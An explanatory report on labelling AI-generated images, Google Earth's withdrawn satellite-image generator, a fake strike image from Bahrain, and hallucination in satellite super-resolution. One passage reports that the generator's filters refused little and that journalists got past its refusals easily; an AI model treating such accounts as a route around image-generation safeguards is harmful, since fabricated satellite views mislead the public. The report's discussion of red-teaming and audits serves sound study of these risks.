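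The researchers acknowledge that their framing of the task may explain some of this. Participants who watch a confession and then answer questions about guilt may assume that the experimenter wants them to use it. Still, the result fits Nash's finding that even obviously fake photographs changed people's estimates.

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans in which written messages also stayed persuasive when labeled as AI-generated. This is weaker evidence about images, because an argument can be sound even if AI wrote it. A viewer who learns that AI drew a bomb crater has lost the only evidence for the crater.

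These findings suggest that a label could tell visitors a reconstruction is AI-generated without preventing it from shaping how they picture the past. A visitor may correctly report that AI made the picture of the man at Pompeii and still imagine him with that face.

### Images without a label

When some images are labeled as AI-generated, people may assume that the rest are genuine. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect. A simple example shows how much of that extra trust is reasonable.

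Suppose a collection contains 1,000 images, of which 200 are generated, and labels cover 60 percent of the generated ones. Then 120 images are labelled and 880 are not. Of those 880, 80 are generated, or about 9 percent, compared with 20 percent of the whole collection. The labels therefore roughly halve the chance that an unlabelled image is generated, so it deserves more trust than before, but not full trust.

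In general, if a share g of all images is generated and labels cover a share c of those, then:

share of unlabelled images that are generated = g(1 − c) / (1 − g·c)

With g at 20 percent, coverage makes this difference:

| Generated images with a label | Unlabelled images that are generated |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 33% | 14% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 90% | 2% |

The second row is close to what happens on social media. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026 and examined 500 of them by hand. The platforms had labelled only 33 percent of the posts that the researchers judged to be deepfakes on subjects such as war and elections.

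The formula covers all generated images, but people worry mostly about deceptive ones, and the makers of those have the most reason to avoid labels. Suppose 40 of the 200 generated images are forgeries, and all 120 labels are on the honest ones. Forgeries are then 4 percent of the whole collection and 4.5 percent of the unlabelled images. Viewers would therefore be wrong to treat a missing label as evidence against forgery, even though every label is accurate.

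*Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, reports an April 2025 experiment with 877 German Instagram users. Each user saw 12 posts, half with AI images and half with news photographs, and judged whether the events shown had really happened. One group saw the label "AI-generated" on three of the six AI images, another saw "Misleading" on three, and a control group saw no labels.

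Both labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images, by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. The text under "Misleading" also stated that AI had generated the image, so the similar results don't show that the choice of words is unimportant. The perceived authenticity of unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100), about a fifth of the size of the drop for labelled images.

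Much of that gain was probably justified. Half of all the images were AI-generated, but only three of the nine unlabelled ones were. A viewer who knew this and couldn't otherwise tell the images apart should have raised their confidence that an unlabelled image was genuine from 50 to 67 percent. The participants, who did not know the proportions, raised theirs by about 2 points. When Pawelczyk and colleagues analysed the images separately, the gain was clear only for the genuine photographs, although the experiment was too small to rule out a similar gain for the unlabelled AI images.

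The average effect on trust was therefore small and mostly harmless in this experiment. It could be larger in a museum's archive or a satellite viewer, where people may assume that staff have checked everything. Explaining the policy might not prevent it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports that the same effect, with fact-checkers' warnings on news, persisted after an explanation.

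Labels for genuine images could help. In an earlier experiment by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, adding "Verified" labels to some news headlines removed the extra trust readers placed in unmarked ones. A map could likewise mark record images with their source and date, generated images as generated, and everything else as unchecked, so that no image would seem approved just because it had no label.

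### Crediting the process

A short label can't describe a picture made in several steps. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, November 2026), a study from MIT, tried a fuller form of credit. People who post an image can list the AI techniques they used and their purpose, attach the source image and prompts, and outline the parts that AI changed. Viewers can open this history, see how often a creator discloses AI use, and blur the generated parts.

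Fifteen creators used the system to post three images each about the conflict between the United States and Iran, working from a fictional reporter's notes. They often described the same image differently. For a fully generated airstrike, nine chose "scene simulation", two chose "visual enhancement" and one chose "audio cleanup", although the picture had no sound. Six marked nearly the whole image as generated, three marked only part of it, and six marked nothing. Nine creators attached a source picture to another image that came without an original.

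The fifteen viewers each rated nine posts. Fourteen viewers said the information helped them decide how much to trust an image. In 26 of the 135 ratings, a viewer was comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust in the image. This is reasonable, because honestly disclosing how an image of an airstrike was faked doesn't show that the airstrike happened.

Before using the system, the participants also tried to recognise three AI-generated images. Thirteen creators and 14 viewers recognised the one with obvious errors, but only four creators and five viewers recognised a satellite image. One image can't represent all satellite views, but many viewers may have to rely on the credit alone to know that an image is AI-generated.

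A study this small is good for finding problems. A fault in the form that confuses one creator in five has about a 96 percent chance of confusing at least one of 15. The creators' contradictory entries therefore show that a credit form needs clearer categories and some way to check the answers. The study is much less useful for measuring benefits. If 14 of 15 viewers find something helpful, the true share in a similar population could be from about 68 percent to nearly 100 percent.

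The study also had no group that saw the same posts without credits. Even with such a group, 15 people in each would have been enough to reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation, and the largest effect on belief in the American label experiments was a third of that.

Another weakness of the system is the message "No AI involvement detected", which it displays when neither the creator nor an automatic detector reports any AI. Viewers could easily take the message as confirmation that an edited photograph is real, but in a separate test the detector missed 65 of 100 images that AI had partly edited. Viewers in the user study had little chance to notice this problem because LeeYouk selected only AI images that the detector had caught.

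### Positions for a label in a map or archive

A label in a map or archive can go inside the picture, beside it, in a separate layer that users switch on, or on a page that opens with a click. The experiments tested versions of all these positions in social media posts, but they used different images, wording and participants, so their results can't be used to rank the positions.

| Position | In a screenshot | Evidence |
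|---|---|---|
| In a corner of the image | Remains unless someone crops it out | Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a small benefit for false claims with AI images, with side effects |
| Below or beside the image | Remains only if it falls inside the rectangle | Wittenberg and colleagues found lower belief, but some people missed the banner |
| In a separate layer | Remains only if the layer is on | LeeYouk tested marked and blurred areas with 15 viewers and no comparison group |
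| Behind a click | Usually lost | LeeYouk tested detailed credits, but a checklist prompted viewers to open them |

A more drastic option is to cover the image until the viewer chooses to see it. The Dais' *Human or AI*, a Canadian report, found that small labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing, and that only a full-screen label significantly reduced exposure. A cover might suit a fake airstrike in a news feed, but it would be tiresome for someone comparing a ruin with its reconstruction. Once the viewer removes the cover, a screenshot also shows no trace of it.

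Labels behind a click are already common. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that Instagram and YouTube put some AI labels only in the post's description, one or two clicks away. The LeeYouk study used a checklist, so it can't show how many people would open such information without a prompt. Users of a satellite viewer might be more curious, but people who see a screenshot of it can't click through to the label.

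One advantage of a layer is that it can show which parts AI changed. Archaeologists already use colour in a similar way to mark the uncertain parts of a reconstruction. A planner who used AI to add trees could switch on an outline around them and see whether the model had also moved a roof. This would work only if the software found the changes by comparing the pixels of the original and edited images, rather than relying on the planner's description.

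Designers can also combine these positions. A map could put a short label inside the picture, where it is most likely to stay in a screenshot, and keep the sources and a full account of the edits behind a click. A single corner label is easy to crop, so the designers could repeat a faint mark across the generated area, though this would hide some detail. To find out which arrangement works best, researchers would need to keep the picture and wording the same, change only the label's position, and ask people which parts came from a camera.

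### European rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Rijsbosch and colleagues describe a four-month grace period, which would have ended on 2 December, for systems already on the market. Companies that provide AI generators must add marks that software can read, such as a watermark or a signed record. People or organisations that use the generators to make a deepfake must visibly disclose that it is AI-generated or manipulated. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

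The Act's definition of a deepfake includes places and objects as well as people. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2026 explicitly mention buildings, include things that could plausibly have existed, and do not require intent to deceive. A photorealistic missile silo on a real satellite view would clearly count as a deepfake if viewers could take it for a record.

The Roman street is harder to classify. It could plausibly have existed, and the guidelines treat photorealism as a strong sign of a deepfake. But a deepfake must also falsely appear authentic or truthful. Hardly anyone would mistake an image of Pompeii in 78 AD for a photograph, though some viewers may take the buildings for archaeologists' findings. Audience and setting also matter under the guidelines, so the same picture might need a visible label in a satellite viewer but not in an obviously fictional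 film. The Act also has lighter rules for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works.

An image can count as manipulated even if only part of it has been edited. The guidelines cover changes that alter a picture's meaning or substance, such as adding, removing or replacing objects, but not standard edits and minor technical corrections, such as cropping, colour adjustment, compression and resizing. Adding trees to a street would therefore normally count as manipulation. AI sharpening could count if it invents a detail such as a window, but not if it only makes an existing one clearer.

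*When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) argues that the important question is whether AI materially changes what a picture communicates, and that "real" and "fake" are too crude for cases such as an extended background. Meta faced this problem when users complained that its "Made with AI" label appeared on images they considered genuine. It changed the label to "AI Info", which avoids falsely claiming that AI made an image but gives viewers less information.

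The AI Act's visible-disclosure duty does not apply to people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, which leaves a large gap. Someone who uses AI at home to make a fake image of a crater and posts it from a personal account may not have to label it, although a newspaper that used AI to make the same image for a story would.

Another European law, the Digital Services Act, partly fills that gap. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce serious risks to society, and lists prominently marking deepfakes as one way to do so. The European Commission designated Google Maps as one of these platforms in 2023. The act covers manipulated images whether or not their makers used AI, so it could apply to a misleading Photoshop edit or computer model, but it does not make labels compulsory in every case.

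Practice is some way behind these expectations. On 21 September 2026, during the grace period, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded pictures and videos from ten AI tools to the four platforms. Of the 17 files, 15 contained marks that standard tools could detect, but the platforms labelled only 36 of 59 uploads. The downloaded posts had lost most of the original provenance information, but kept the marks that Google's and OpenAI's own tools detect.

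### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies to companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment moved its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. Providers must add a hidden disclosure to the content their systems create. They must also offer a visible one, including for existing images that the system alters, but unlike the EU, California lets the user decide whether to include it. A provider could therefore comply with the law while giving a planner an edited view of a street with no visible sign of AI.

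China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, are broader. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, they require both visible labels and hidden metadata labels on AI-generated text, audio, video and images. They also penalise people who remove labels or who label human-made content as AI-generated. The latter penalty addresses an unusual form of the liar's dividend, in which someone tries to discredit a genuine photograph by falsely labelling it as AI-generated. Services that significantly alter existing content must also add visible labels, so the rules can cover a partly edited aerial view.

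| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act | China's labelling rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 August 2026, with four months' grace for existing systems | 2 August 2026 | September 2025 |
| Hidden or machine-readable mark | Required from providers | Required from large providers | Required |
| Visible label | Required for deepfakes, except in purely personal use | Offered to the user as an option | Required |
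| Partly edited images | Covered if the edit changes the substance | Visible option covers altered images | Covered if the service significantly alters content |

Screenshots are hard to classify under all of these laws, because taking one doesn't generate anything. The European guidelines treat cropping and compression as minor changes, so a screenshot of a real ruin doesn't become AI-generated. By the same reasoning, a screenshot of a fake silo should still count as a deepfake, but the person who posts it may not have made the fake or know where it came from. In China, someone who deliberately crops out a label risks a penalty for removing it, but the same may not apply to someone who innocently captures only the middle of the screen.

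From 1 January 2027, California's amendment requires large online platforms, among other duties, to show users the provenance information that arrives with an upload and not to knowingly remove it. A platform will usually have no such information to show for a screenshot of a generated view unless it can read the watermark.

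## The image generator in Google Earth

Google's generator was open to the public for little more than a day. In that time, journalists and researchers used it to fake scenes of war, disaster and political trouble, and ran some of the results through watermark checkers and detectors. These quick demonstrations show how well the filters and watermarks worked in a real product, but they were not designed to find out what viewers believed.

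### What Google offered

The generator ran in the web version of Google Earth. A user opened a project (a personal map for saving places and notes) and captured a view as the starting picture. The user could then refine the generated image with further requests. According to Google's help page, the feature works only with overhead imagery, so it presumably couldn't edit Street View's road-level photographs.

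People could save a finished picture only inside their own projects, and Google did not support downloading it or sharing it outside Google Earth. Each picture had a visible watermark and a hidden one. Access to the feature was less restricted. Deepfake Watch notes that it was available worldwide from the first day, with no waiting list, vetting or paid tier.

Some later accounts contradict the help page. The Cypriot newspaper Politis, summarizing the BBC's reporting in *BBC*, says users could download the images. Hong (2026), in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*, writes that Google used only digital watermarks, which viewers would not notice. The help page is probably right on both points. In its withdrawal statement, Google complained about screenshots, not downloads, and Tech Brew's *Google Earth, now with a side of potentially harmful fantasy*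 says every image had a Gemini watermark that was easy to crop out.

In the launch post, Horowitz proposed five kinds of use: a "hyper-realistic" Pompeii of 78 AD for schools, an infographic about the Statue of Liberty, a shopping district on an empty lot in Tokyo, a cabin beside a lake, and Google's own campus as a science-fiction city with flying transport pods. Nobody would mistake the flying pods for something real, but the cabin was supposed to look photorealistic. That helps a client imagine a house, though it would help a forger just as much. Realism is harder to justify for Pompeii because pupils, unlike the client, can't later compare the picture with a finished building.

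### From launch to withdrawal

*Nano Banana image generation comes to Google Earth* (Bonk, 2026) reported the launch at 8:30 a.m. Eastern time on Thursday 30 July. The Dutch researcher Henk van Ess soon published his first fakes, and other investigators began to object. The same day, Google replied on X that it took misinformation seriously, watermarked every image and blocked harmful topics.

The generator was still working on Friday, when AFP tested it. By 2:15 p.m. Eastern time that day, NPR had reported the withdrawal in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026). The feature therefore lasted just under 30 hours, counting from the first news of it. Bonifacic (2026), in *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools*, says people had "less than a day" to use it, which may be true if the button took several hours to reach users. Deepfake Watch's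 figure of "under 48 hours" is correct but imprecise.

Google said it was "rolling back" the feature while it worked on stronger guardrails, though Hong's headline says Google discontinued it. The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026) confirms that the button had disappeared. Hong asked Google whether the feature would return but had received no answer by 7 August.

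In early December 2026, four months later, there were still no news reports that the feature had returned. Google could have quietly restored it for a few testers, but the investigators who protested in July would probably have noticed a public relaunch. A return remains possible, since *Google pulls its Earth AI image tool one day after launch*, in The Next Web, points out that Google also paused Gemini's pictures of people in 2024 and later rebuilt the safeguards.

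### Scenes the testers made

Many of the test images showed weapons or war damage. Van Ess added a nuclear plant to an image of Iran and a bomb crater beside a hospital in one of Gaza. The Federation of American Scientists placed its false missile silo in Russia, and AFP generated an image of an Islamic State training ground in Syria. For *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry*, an Axios reporter added missile sites to images of Iran and craters to an American air base.

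Other testers chose famous places. NPR generated images of a fire on Kharg Island, Iran's oil terminal, and a flood at the US Capitol. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, generated images of the Eiffel Tower toppled, the Great Pyramid of Giza in a sinkhole and Russian tanks in Kyiv.

Some of the less spectacular fakes might have been harder to disprove. 404 Media's *Google Earth’s New AI Lets Anyone Fabricate Completely Bullshit Satellite Images*, one of the first reports on the problem, included a fake homeless encampment in Los Angeles among its tests. AFP generated an image of a suspicious warehouse full of vans in Georgia, a state that Donald Trump has falsely accused of widespread election fraud. Few people could say whether a particular warehouse had vans outside it last week, while millions would know that the Eiffel Tower was still standing.

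The image generator's filters blocked very little. Van Ess told NPR that "nothing was refused", and named four scenes. If the filters refused half of all such requests, four in a row would get through only about one time in 16, so they probably refused fewer than half. BBC Verify's journalists did run into some refusals, but got around them with little effort, according to Malwarebytes' *Online backlash ends in Google rolling back Google Earth AI tool* (2026).

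Nobody has published a refusal rate, and one can't be calculated from these reports because testers write about the fakes they managed to make. An audit would need to submit a fixed list of harmful and harmless requests and count the refusals in each group. The harmless requests matter because a filter that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

Even a well-tested filter would have trouble with many of these scenes. An engineer planning flood defences for Washington might want the same picture of a flooded Capitol that NPR made. The picture becomes a hoax when somebody posts it with the words "happening now", and Google's filter can't check a caption that someone adds later. Images of tanks in Kyiv have fewer innocent uses, so a filter can do more to block them.

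The quality of the fakes also varied. The Next Web describes the fabricated scenes as indistinguishable at a glance from the real views underneath. But in PC Gamer's *Google Earth let me turn my hometown into a warzone*, some of the tanks the writer generated were as large as buildings, though the writer found van Ess's refugees at the Mexican border troublingly real. Both accounts are credible, since testers naturally publish their most convincing pictures, as a forger would.

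### What the watermark checks found

Google told critics that anyone unsure about an image could ask the Gemini app or use Google Lens, its visual search tool, to look for the hidden SynthID mark. Van Ess tried a Google verification tool on his own fakes, and Deepfake Watch reports that the tool found no mark. BBC Verify got Gemini to call some of its fakes real.

The Federation of American Scientists wrote that researchers had "quickly disproved" Google's assurance. The researchers showed that the check does not always work, but not that the marks were missing. Users couldn't download the pictures, so van Ess presumably checked screenshots or a recording, which may have lost the mark. Gemini may have classified BBC Verify's fakes by their appearance alone.

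The detector results are weaker evidence than they look. Tech Brew reports that a popular detector gave van Ess's fake imagery a 0.8 percent likelihood of being AI. Deepfake Watch reports that the detection company Hive gave it a score of 1 percent for "AI Generated Video". These may well be the same test, because van Ess had posted a screen recording. The recording was a real video of a computer screen showing a generated still image, so a low score for AI video was not entirely wrong, but it didn't help anyone tell whether Iran had a new nuclear plant.

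Visible marks have a mixed record too. DW's *Fact check* (2026) describes a supposed satellite view of burning oil fields in Qatar, which circulated on X during the war between the United States, Israel and Iran. Gemini's mark in the lower right corner made the fake easy to expose, but it didn't stop people from reposting the picture many times.

### The fake strike in Bahrain

The fake view of the US Navy's base in Bahrain, which appeared about five months before Google's launch, is better evidence of what forgers do because somebody made it to deceive. Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted two satellite images on X that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike. The newspaper claimed the equipment was "completely destroyed" (quoted in Chopra, 2026, *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*).

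Fact-checkers exposed the images within days of the war's first strikes on 28 February 2026. Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, an Australian fact-check dated 3 March, lists several kinds of evidence:

- The base in the "before" image was in Manama, the capital of Bahrain, and not in Qatar.
- The "after" image contained extra buildings at its top and bottom edges that were absent from the "before" image.
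- Google's checker found a SynthID mark and reported that Google AI had made "all or part" of the picture.

DW matched the "before" image to the Google Earth capture of 10 February 2025. The parked cars are in the same positions in the "after" image, which would be very unlikely more than a year later and after an air strike. Pixel Envy dates the fake to 2025, perhaps because it confused the fake's date with that of the capture.

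The hidden watermark was still detectable after the picture had spread on social media, but van Ess's pictures later failed a check there. Two cases are too few to show how often the watermark survives.

Reports of the fake's reach differ, mostly because they count different things. DW gives over 950,000 views for the Tehran Times post. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1494* refers to millions of views and also mentions other posts. anlen and Gregory (2026), in *Google Earth AI Fiasco Underscores Why Tech Firms Must Listen*, put the reach at hundreds of thousands before investigators exposed the fake. Deepfake Watch says that all 950,000 views came before the fact-checks, but some may have come later, because DW published that figure on 29 March, almost four weeks after the Australian report.

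Iran did attack the base in Bahrain. DW reports that verified satellite images from Planet Labs and Airbus, published in *The New York Times*, show damage there. According to Summers, other genuine images show damage to the white dome that appears in the fake. Al Jazeera reported that two missiles had hit Al Udeid, the American base in Qatar that many posts named.

A reader who believed the fake would have been wrong about the place and details of the damage, but right that Iran had struck American bases. This made it harder to refute than a fake showing an invented strike, because news of real damage seemed to confirm it. It also gave anyone who wanted to deny the real damage a proven forgery to cite.

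Many satellite companies had limited public access to detailed images during the war to keep armies from using them for targeting. DW thinks fabricated images filled the gap. People looking for a current view of a base could find a fake more easily than a photograph. Forgers used older Google Earth images to make the fakes, and the same images proved that they were forged.

### How much a separate map protects

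Google's main defence was that the generator's pictures stayed out of the map that everyone else saw, which was an important safeguard. *Adding an AI tool to Google Earth shook our trust in maps* (Cheshire, 2026), an essay by a geographer, suggests a loss of trust that had been built over centuries. It recalls the Kong Mountains, a nonexistent range in West Africa that mapmakers copied from one another through most of the nineteenth century. Nothing that a user generated in July 2026 could enter the shared map in that way.

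Checking a screenshot against the real map would help more if the thing pictured takes a long time to appear. A nuclear plant takes years to build, so a recent view of empty desert is good evidence against one. But a bomb crater appears in a second, and NPR notes that Google Earth's imagery is not always up to date. A view from last year can't show whether a bomb fell yesterday. The fakes that matter most in a war often show things that can appear this quickly.

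The Next Web repeats van Ess's complaint that removing one real building from Google Earth takes a government request, while adding a fake one took a sentence. The comparison is unfair because the request would change the map for everybody, while the sentence changed a picture in one person's project.

Pixel Envy compares Google's decision to Oxford University Press adding a generator of new words to its online dictionary, which is a closer analogy. The invented words would stay out of the real entries, but people would start to see screenshots of generated definitions in the dictionary's typeface.

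### Fakes were already possible

Google could also argue that nobody needs a Google Earth feature to fake a satellite image. Two of its critics, anlen and Gregory of WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, acknowledge this. The Bahrain forger had already used a Google Earth view and, judging by the watermark, Google's own AI. Both remained available after Google removed the button in July.

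Jake Godin, a senior researcher at Bellingcat, told NPR that the button was "just streamlining the process" and expected more fakes as a result. The time saved would matter little to a state-aligned newspaper, which needed one picture and could spend an hour on it. It would matter more to someone unskilled who wanted a picture of an explosion while the rumour was still fresh. Godin's prediction is plausible for such people, but the feature didn't last long enough for anybody to count the fakes they made.

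The argument that fakes were already possible also weakens the case for the feature. An architect can take a screenshot of an empty lot and give it to an image editor, just as the Bahrain forger did with the naval base. If the withdrawal barely inconvenienced forgers, the same is probably true of architects. Google said it had seen geospatial professionals use the feature for "a range of useful purposes", but gave no examples in its statement. GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that verifies images from conflicts, claimed that disinformation was the main and perhaps the only practical use. That was an exaggeration, since showing a client how a cabin would look beside a lake is also a practical use.

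Critics also object to where the fakes came from. A screenshot made with Google's button may look the same as one edited elsewhere, so van Ess's point about borrowed credibility depends on what people know about Google Earth. Hong quotes van Ess's warning that an official shown a genuine photograph of an atrocity can now answer "AI", and that to do so the official only "needs everyone to know the tool exists".

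If van Ess is right, the withdrawal could not undo the damage, and the protests may have added to it, because many people who never used the feature read that Google Earth could make fake bomb craters. That doesn't mean the critics should have kept quiet, since the feature would have become well known anyway if it had stayed online. A fair-minded reader would also have learned that Google removed it, but an official who wants to dismiss a photograph has no reason to mention the removal.

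Trust in satellite images may also have been too high to begin with. Brady Africk, who analyses such images at the American Enterprise Institute, told DW that people assume that what is hard to photograph must be hard to fake, but "there's no such link". Editing a copy of a satellite image costs almost nothing, even though the satellite itself is expensive. On this view, a little more doubt about unsourced screenshots would be healthy, as long as it did not extend to dated images from a known satellite company.

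A company's name on an image also needs checking. DW describes an account on X that posed as MizarVision, a satellite-intelligence company in Shanghai that had no X account. The impostor posted fake images of burning oil facilities in Qatar with the company's logo.

### Assessing the risk before release

anlen and Gregory think that Google should have found these problems before the launch. They call for rigorous risk assessments, consultation with outside experts and the communities affected, and safeguards in proportion to the danger. In their view, a product that people rely on for verification needs stricter standards than an ordinary creative app, and companies should have to show that a new feature is safe instead of leaving journalists to deal with the results. WITNESS had warned in 2024 that AI could fabricate evidence of military operations and damage at real places.

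Evan Hill, a visual investigator at *The Washington Post*, publicly asked whether and how Google had "red teamed" the idea. Red teaming means having people try to misuse a product before its release. Google may have done this, since its ban on exports suggests that somebody had thought about images leaving the program. However, users can get around the ban by taking a screenshot.

The image generator failed quickly, which supports WITNESS. A handful of outsiders, working separately and without special access, found its main weaknesses within hours. A few invited investigators could presumably have done the same in an afternoon, at little cost to Google. Google said it withdrew the generator because people "uniquely trust" Google Earth and had shared screenshots. It must have known about that trust for years, and the screenshots were easy to predict.

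An assessment would have been less useful for deciding whether to launch at all. Red teamers can show that the filter permits an image of a bomb crater beside a hospital, but they can't predict how many people will make one, how many viewers will believe it, or how much planners and teachers will benefit from the feature. Google would still have had to weigh unknown harms against unknown benefits. It could have reduced the uncertainty by first giving the feature to several hundred planners and teachers, to learn what they used it for and how often the pictures ended up elsewhere without an explanation. Instead, Google learned this after releasing the feature worldwide.

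### Was anyone deceived?

No source identifies anyone who believed a picture from Google Earth's generator was real. Hong writes that users abused the system to create images "meant for disinformation", but the examples are images van Ess made as warnings, showing a nuclear plant in Iran and refugees near the Mexican border. GeoConfirmed said it was already seeing people create military positions and relabel buildings as schools. The group described some of this as experimenting and didn't say whether anyone had passed the results off as real.

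Google's statement is equally unclear. It refers to screenshots that "appear to violate our policies", and Schenck notes that the company gave no further details. Some of those screenshots may have been hoaxes. Others were probably the critics' demonstrations, which were the feature's most widely shared pictures and showed the kind of scene that Google's rules discourage.

Other fakes have had real effects because people believed them. An AI image of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly rattled financial markets in 2023, according to AFP, and the false picture of a damaged bridge in Lancaster stopped trains. Coverage of the Google Earth feature mentions no such effect. This is only weak evidence that nobody was fooled, because the feature was online for less than 30 hours, investigators were watching for its output, and people don't notice a successful fake.

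Even for the Bahrain fake, whose view count is known, it is unclear how many people believed the picture. If believers accounted for 1 percent of the 950,000 views, that would be 9,500 views, and if they accounted for half, it would be 475,000. Some people viewed the picture more than once, and others already knew it was fake when they went to see it.

Google could narrow the range for its own feature. It presumably has records of how many pictures people generated and how many requests the filter blocked, and it knows which screenshots prompted the withdrawal. If Google shared those screenshots, outside researchers could find the original posts, check whether the people who posted them said they had used AI, and read the replies for signs that people believed them.

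## Coloured, sharpened and invented pictures in archives and investigations

Google kept its generated pictures out of the shared map, but archives and investigators often have no such barrier. A map company may show only the sharpened version of a satellite image, a colourised photograph may reach far more people than the black-and-white print, and police may publish a face that software partly made up. Each of these pictures mixes measured and invented content, and viewers can't tell which parts are invented.

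### Sixteen pixels from one

Super-resolution is the hardest of these changes to notice, because the result looks like the same photograph taken with a better camera. Researchers often test it on Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission whose free images cover the same places about every five days. In its sharpest colour bands, one pixel covers a square 10 metres across, roughly the size of a house. Researchers commonly aim for pixels 2.5 metres across, which turns each original pixel into a four-by-four grid.

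Suppose the satellite finds that one pixel reflects 30 percent of the sunlight. If x₁ to x₁₆ are the reflectances of the 16 small squares inside it, the measurement fixes roughly their average:

(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₆) / 16 = 0.30

The satellite measures only the average reflectance of the 16 squares, here 30 percent, which isn't enough to determine the value of each one. Bare soil that reflects 30 percent everywhere fits the measurement. So does grass that reflects 20 percent with a bright object covering four squares and reflecting 60 percent, because (12 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.60) / 16 is also 0.30. There are 1,820 ways to choose those four squares. In a two-by-two block they would look like a shed, and in a row like a parked lorry. The satellite's reading is the same for both, so the model has to fill in the arrangement from what it learned in training.

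A real pixel is only approximately the average of the finer pixels within it, because its value depends on how the satellite forms its images, as Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Sentinel-2 to 1-m Imagery*. Neighbouring pixels and other colour bands also provide some information about the missing detail, but the shortage of measurements grows quickly as the pixels shrink. Chen and colleagues go from 10 metres to 1 metre, so each pixel becomes 100, and they acknowledge that most of the fine structure, such as individual buildings and narrow roads, has to come from patterns the model learned in training.

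Better models can't remove this problem, as Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, show mathematically. The simplest case involves two different scenes, x and x′, that would give the satellite the same reading. A model that sees only the reading and always gives one answer, z, must give it for both scenes. The distances between the answer and the two scenes then obey the triangle inequality:

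‖x − z‖ + ‖z − x′‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖

The answer is therefore wrong for at least one of the scenes by at least half the distance between them. More training can improve the model's guess about which scene is more likely, but the result will still be a guess.

Iagaru and colleagues also tested which details can be determined from a Sentinel-2 image. They altered a 2.5-metre image so that buildings in good condition no longer appeared to be. The altered image looked realistic, and at 10-metre resolution it was almost identical to the original, so no model could determine the buildings' condition from the 10-metre image alone. When they tried to remove a group of houses in the same way, they could only blur them, because the houses also affected the 10-metre pixels. A model whose output is consistent with its input will show something similar there. An investigator could therefore use a sharpened image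 as evidence that a village exists, but not as evidence that its roofs survived a bombardment.

### Measuring what a model adds

Most researchers judge sharpened images with general quality scores, which can be high even when details are false. In tests on brain scans and pictures of industrial products, *HalluGen (2025)* found that images containing false details got better standard scores than slightly blurred images that were correct. *Hallucination Score (2025)* gives examples from ordinary photographs in which the usual scores did not reflect false details that people noticed.

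People do not agree on those details either. For *HalluGen*, two experts marked the false regions in 50 images, and their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *VHA (2026)* describes an automated score that matches human judgements better than the standard scores, but human judgements are an unreliable benchmark if experts differ this much.

Researchers can sometimes check a sharpened satellite image against a real photograph of the same place taken on the same day. In *A Comprehensive Benchmark for Optical Remote Sensing Image Super-Resolution*, Aybar, Montero and colleagues (2024) compare the sharpened image with both the coarse original, enlarged without added detail, and a real high-resolution picture. Their unit of measurement is the distance between the coarse and real pictures. A sharpened patch 0.3 units from the real picture and 0.9 from the coarse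 one counts as an improvement. If a patch is 0.2 units from the coarse picture and 0.9 from the real one, the model has omitted detail. A patch 1.5 units from both counts as a hallucination because it contains detail that matches neither.

These are some of the results published with *opensr-test*, ESA OpenSR's software for this benchmark. The first three columns compare patches of 16 by 16 pixels, using a neural network that approximates how similar two pictures look to people. The last column compares the brightness of single pixels.

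| Model | Improved | Omitted | Invented | Invented, by single pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satlas | 34% | 6% | 60% | 80% |
| SR4RS | 47% | 19% | 34% | 73% |
| OpenSR's own model | 27% | 67% | 6% | 34% |
| SuperImage | 8% | 88% | 4% | 20% |

The share of invented detail depends heavily on how researchers measure it, and for SR4RS it is a third on one measure and almost three-quarters on the other. The models rank in the same order on both measures, so the benchmark is better for comparing models than for estimating how much of an image is false. The two cautious models invent little mainly because they don't add much detail of any kind.

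Three experts agreed on the settings that separate the comparison's categories, and other experts might have chosen differently. One set of reference photographs was blurrier than its stated resolution, which made every model seem to invent more. Satlas normally uses several images of a place but had only one here. The group behind the benchmark also developed one of the models in the table.

### Using a sharpened image when its error is known

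The case for super-resolution is that high-resolution satellite images are expensive and infrequent, and that many users can tolerate some error if they know where it is. In *Trustworthy Super-Resolution of Multispectral Sentinel-2 Imagery With Latent Diffusion*, Donike, Aybar and colleagues (2025) use a model to sharpen the same image many times, then map how much the results vary. If a bright object in a 10-metre pixel is a shed in some versions and a lorry in others, the map marks that spot as uncertain. In their examples, water varied little, while roads, field edges and buildings varied more. Generating the extra versions multiplies the computation needed by 10 to 20.

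Versions that agree can still all be wrong. One of Donike and colleagues' test fields had a faint diagonal line that almost disappeared from the coarse image, and the model did not restore it in any version. A user who trusted the areas where the versions varied little could conclude that there was no line, which would matter if it was a track or a trench.

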